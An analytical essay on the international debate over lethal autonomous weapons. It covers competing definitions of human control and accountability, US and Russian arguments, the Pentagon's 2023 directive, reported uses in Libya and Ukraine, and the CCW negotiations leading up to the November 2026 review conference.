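Article 36 started with two cases that it expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control, and in the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what is happening. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that real control would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and a user with accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the result he wants. The user must also be able to intervene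 in time, and someone must be accountable. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a looser test in 2015, based on how armed forces already use weapons. Under this test, people have control if they make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have trained with a properly tested weapon.

Suppose an officer launches a munition that will attack any enemy radar it finds in a ten-mile square over six hours. Horowitz and Scharre's test could allow this if she knows the area and the weapon well. Roff and Moyes would also ask whether she could call the munition back if refugees camped beside a radar in the fifth hour. Asaro would reject the launch because he wanted a human judgement in each case.

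American officials preferred the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They argued in the US paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that an operator who approved each strike by reflex could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement. They also argued that a self-guiding weapon might carry out a commander's intentions more faithfully than one that a person aims by hand. The first point is good and close to Sparrow's worry about the fighter pilot who trusts his computer, but it leaves "appropriate" just as vague.

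By September 2025 the negotiators were discussing a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The older phrase also remained in use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that at a consultation in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that allowed neither.

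The text that the experts finally agreed in September 2026 requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the laws of war. An Italian delegate said that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. "Indirectly" might cover an officer who only sets a weapon's limits before launch. Asaro and Heyns thought a human should decide on each killing even if a machine would obey the law perfectly. If control serves only to ensure compliance, however, it becomes less necessary as machines improve.

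### Accountability in the official texts

The experts agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. Under one principle, people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, states must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

Like the diplomats, Sparrow had held that a machine cannot be accountable. He feared that nobody else could be either, but the diplomats concluded that responsibility must stay with people. They did not explain why it would be fair to blame an officer for a decision she did not control. They agreed to avoid anthropomorphising the technology in policy, which amounts to rejecting Sparrow's premise that a weapon might make its own decisions. That is reasonable for the weapons armies have now. The principle also removes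 the excuse Alston had worried about in 2010, that the machine was to blame.

The principle does not specify which person must answer, or for what. Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that the diplomats sometimes used "responsibility" to mean legal liability and sometimes to mean human control. It also pointed out that the principles mentioned possible policy measures but contained none.

Member states reaffirmed the principles in 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the fact that the March 2026 draft still ruled out transferring responsibility or accountability to machines. The text agreed in September also includes measures on accountability, but according to the United Nations transcript, France listed their practical implementation among the subjects that experts still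 had to work out. Twelve years of talks had therefore produced agreement that people must answer for these weapons, but little on how investigators or courts would hold them to account.

### Arkin's argument in American papers

American diplomats made a case close to Arkin's. In the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), they held that the law of war already provided "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. A year later they argued in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* that autonomy could help armies to spare civilians, and they described five ways:

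- munitions could destroy or disarm themselves after a set time
- software could make commanders more aware of civilians nearby
- software could forecast the damage from an attack more accurately
- automated targeting could make weapons more precise
- machines could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

Arkin had put the last of these first among his six reasons for expecting robots to behave better than soldiers. The others support a weaker claim than his, because a mine that disarms itself after a month protects farmers without identifying anybody, and a commander with a better map of where civilians are still chooses the target himself.

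*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) separates three uses of autonomy: hitting a target that a person has chosen, advising a person about which targets to choose, and attacking targets that nobody knew about when the weapon was activated. Critics mainly object to the third. Most of the five benefits come from the first two, so they are good reasons for precise weapons and better information but weak evidence that machines should choose targets.

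The argument has changed little since. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that appropriate autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities" (quoted in Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). As evidence it again cited "state practice", meaning what armies already do. Russia's delegate had made a similar argument in September 2026, claiming that the weapons had big advantages in meeting the requirements of humanitarian law. Neither government compared the error rates of autonomous weapons with those of attentive crews who had the same information, which is the comparison needed to support Arkin's claim.

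### The Pentagon's 2023 directive

The Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The new version kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged, and still required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and review by senior officials. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the chairman in that review. The department also required the weapons to comply with its 2020 ethical principles for AI, and created a working group to advise officials on whether a weapon needed review and how to prepare for it.

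One change loosened the rules by extending the exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases. It now also covered those that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against other equipment. The signatories of the 2010 Berlin statement had rejected this kind of exception. The risk to civilians is small in mid-ocean, but two unmanned fleets that defend themselves automatically could start a fight that neither government wanted, as Altmann had feared.

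The directive also became part of American diplomacy. At a conference in The Hague in early 2023, the United States presented non-binding principles for military AI based on Pentagon policies. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing.

### What armies have used

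The best-known claim about an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The report did not establish that a Kargu-2 had operated autonomously in any particular attack or had killed anybody, but many newspapers presented the episode as the first time a robot had killed people on its own. The manufacturer said that an operator had to authorise strikes on people.

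The war in Ukraine provides firmer evidence of a more limited kind of autonomy. Some drones there have "last-mile" software, which takes over the steering during the final approach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Typically a pilot locks on to a vehicle, and the drone keeps following it even if jamming cuts the radio link. As Sparrow predicted, jamming has pushed armies towards autonomy. But a person still chooses the target, so the Pentagon would classify such a drone as semi-autonomous. In Gaza, Israel has used AI to compile lists of targets, but people carry out the attacks.

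It is disputed whether fully autonomous lethal weapons have been used. In November 2026 experts said there was no evidence yet that they were in use, according to a German news agency report cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. In *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed to press accounts of early use in Ukraine. Other activists said the weapons had been deployed in a few instances but not widely, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

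Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx gun in its automatic mode and the radar-hunting Harpy are autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, and both have been in service for decades. People who say no autonomous weapon is in use usually mean a weapon that picks out people or vehicles on a battlefield.

It is also hard to prove whether a pilot or software chose a target. The drone's wreckage may not show this, and only the army that launched the drone is likely to have the records. In 2010 Alston asked for unmanned weapons that would make investigation easier, but no treaty yet requires this.

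### From a failed conference to an agreed text

Supporters of a treaty hoped to begin negotiations at the review conference of December 2021. By then, forty countries had called for new law, but the conference did not agree to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking it. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 and a vague instruction to consider proposals.

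In 2023 supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty by 2026. In November the first General Assembly resolution on the subject received 164 votes in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024). Russia and India voted against it and the United States in favour. The resolution asked mainly for a report on governments' views, which makes the United States' support less surprising.

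The same month, the convention's members told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document without settling whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it during thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

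Defining the weapons had been a major obstacle. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon's definition includes only selecting and engaging. Requiring a weapon to identify its target may exclude simple devices such as pressure mines, which attack whatever sets them off without identifying it.

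The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An American delegate praised the agreed description of the weapons, which had "long eluded" the group. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human control. Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

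The consensus rule produced both the agreement and its limits. Every major military power in the convention has approved the text, which was not true of any earlier description of these weapons. But the text lacks the ethical passages, where the objection to letting a machine decide who dies would most likely have appeared. That objection had motivated Asaro and Heyns, and campaigners still put it first.

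### The November 2026 review conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The main proposals for the next stage differed in length and in legal ambition:

| Proposed by | Length of the talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | One year | A binding protocol |
| Chair of the conference | Two years | A binding protocol |
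| United States | Five years | A non-binding instrument |

The campaigners set out their demand in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines outside human control. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had suggested negotiating an instrument but leaving its legal force undecided.

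The United States argued that existing law was sufficient and that governments could update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changed. It also wanted to avoid separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and countries that did not. These are advantages of non-binding rules, but a government can abandon such rules when a war makes them inconvenient, which is when civilians would need them most.

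Russia went further in resisting restrictions. Its delegate had said in September that there was no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also insisted that the convention, where Russia can veto any result, was the best place for the talks and that moving them elsewhere would be counterproductive.

The Red Cross committee wanted a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots took nearly the same position, which was narrower than its 2013 demand for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Both positions would allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

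Counts of the states on the campaigners' side vary. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed 130 as supporters of a binding instrument and more than 70 as ready to negotiate from the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument to be negotiated. At the conference itself, around 100 demanded binding rules within a short time, according to Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The figures measure different things. A state can vote for a resolution without promising to press for a treaty. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against taking the subject to another forum.

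On the opening day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it. According to Infocom, Russia's objections later led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. The conference never carried out its planned review of the convention and its existing protocols.

The talks ran past their Friday deadline and ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November. Negotiators had spent hours on a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters. The members therefore agreed that the experts would "develop" an instrument. The Associated Press reported the verb as "elaborate". According to Anews, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028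 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The result included the chair's timetable but not the legal commitment that the United States and Russia opposed. It improved modestly on the 2023 mandate, since the experts are now to develop an instrument, not only its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross committee regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots condemned a "watered-down mandate" and complained that the organisers had shut civil society out of many discussions. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

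Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate if the convention failed. If supporters stay with the convention, any one of its 128 members can still block a binding protocol in 2028.
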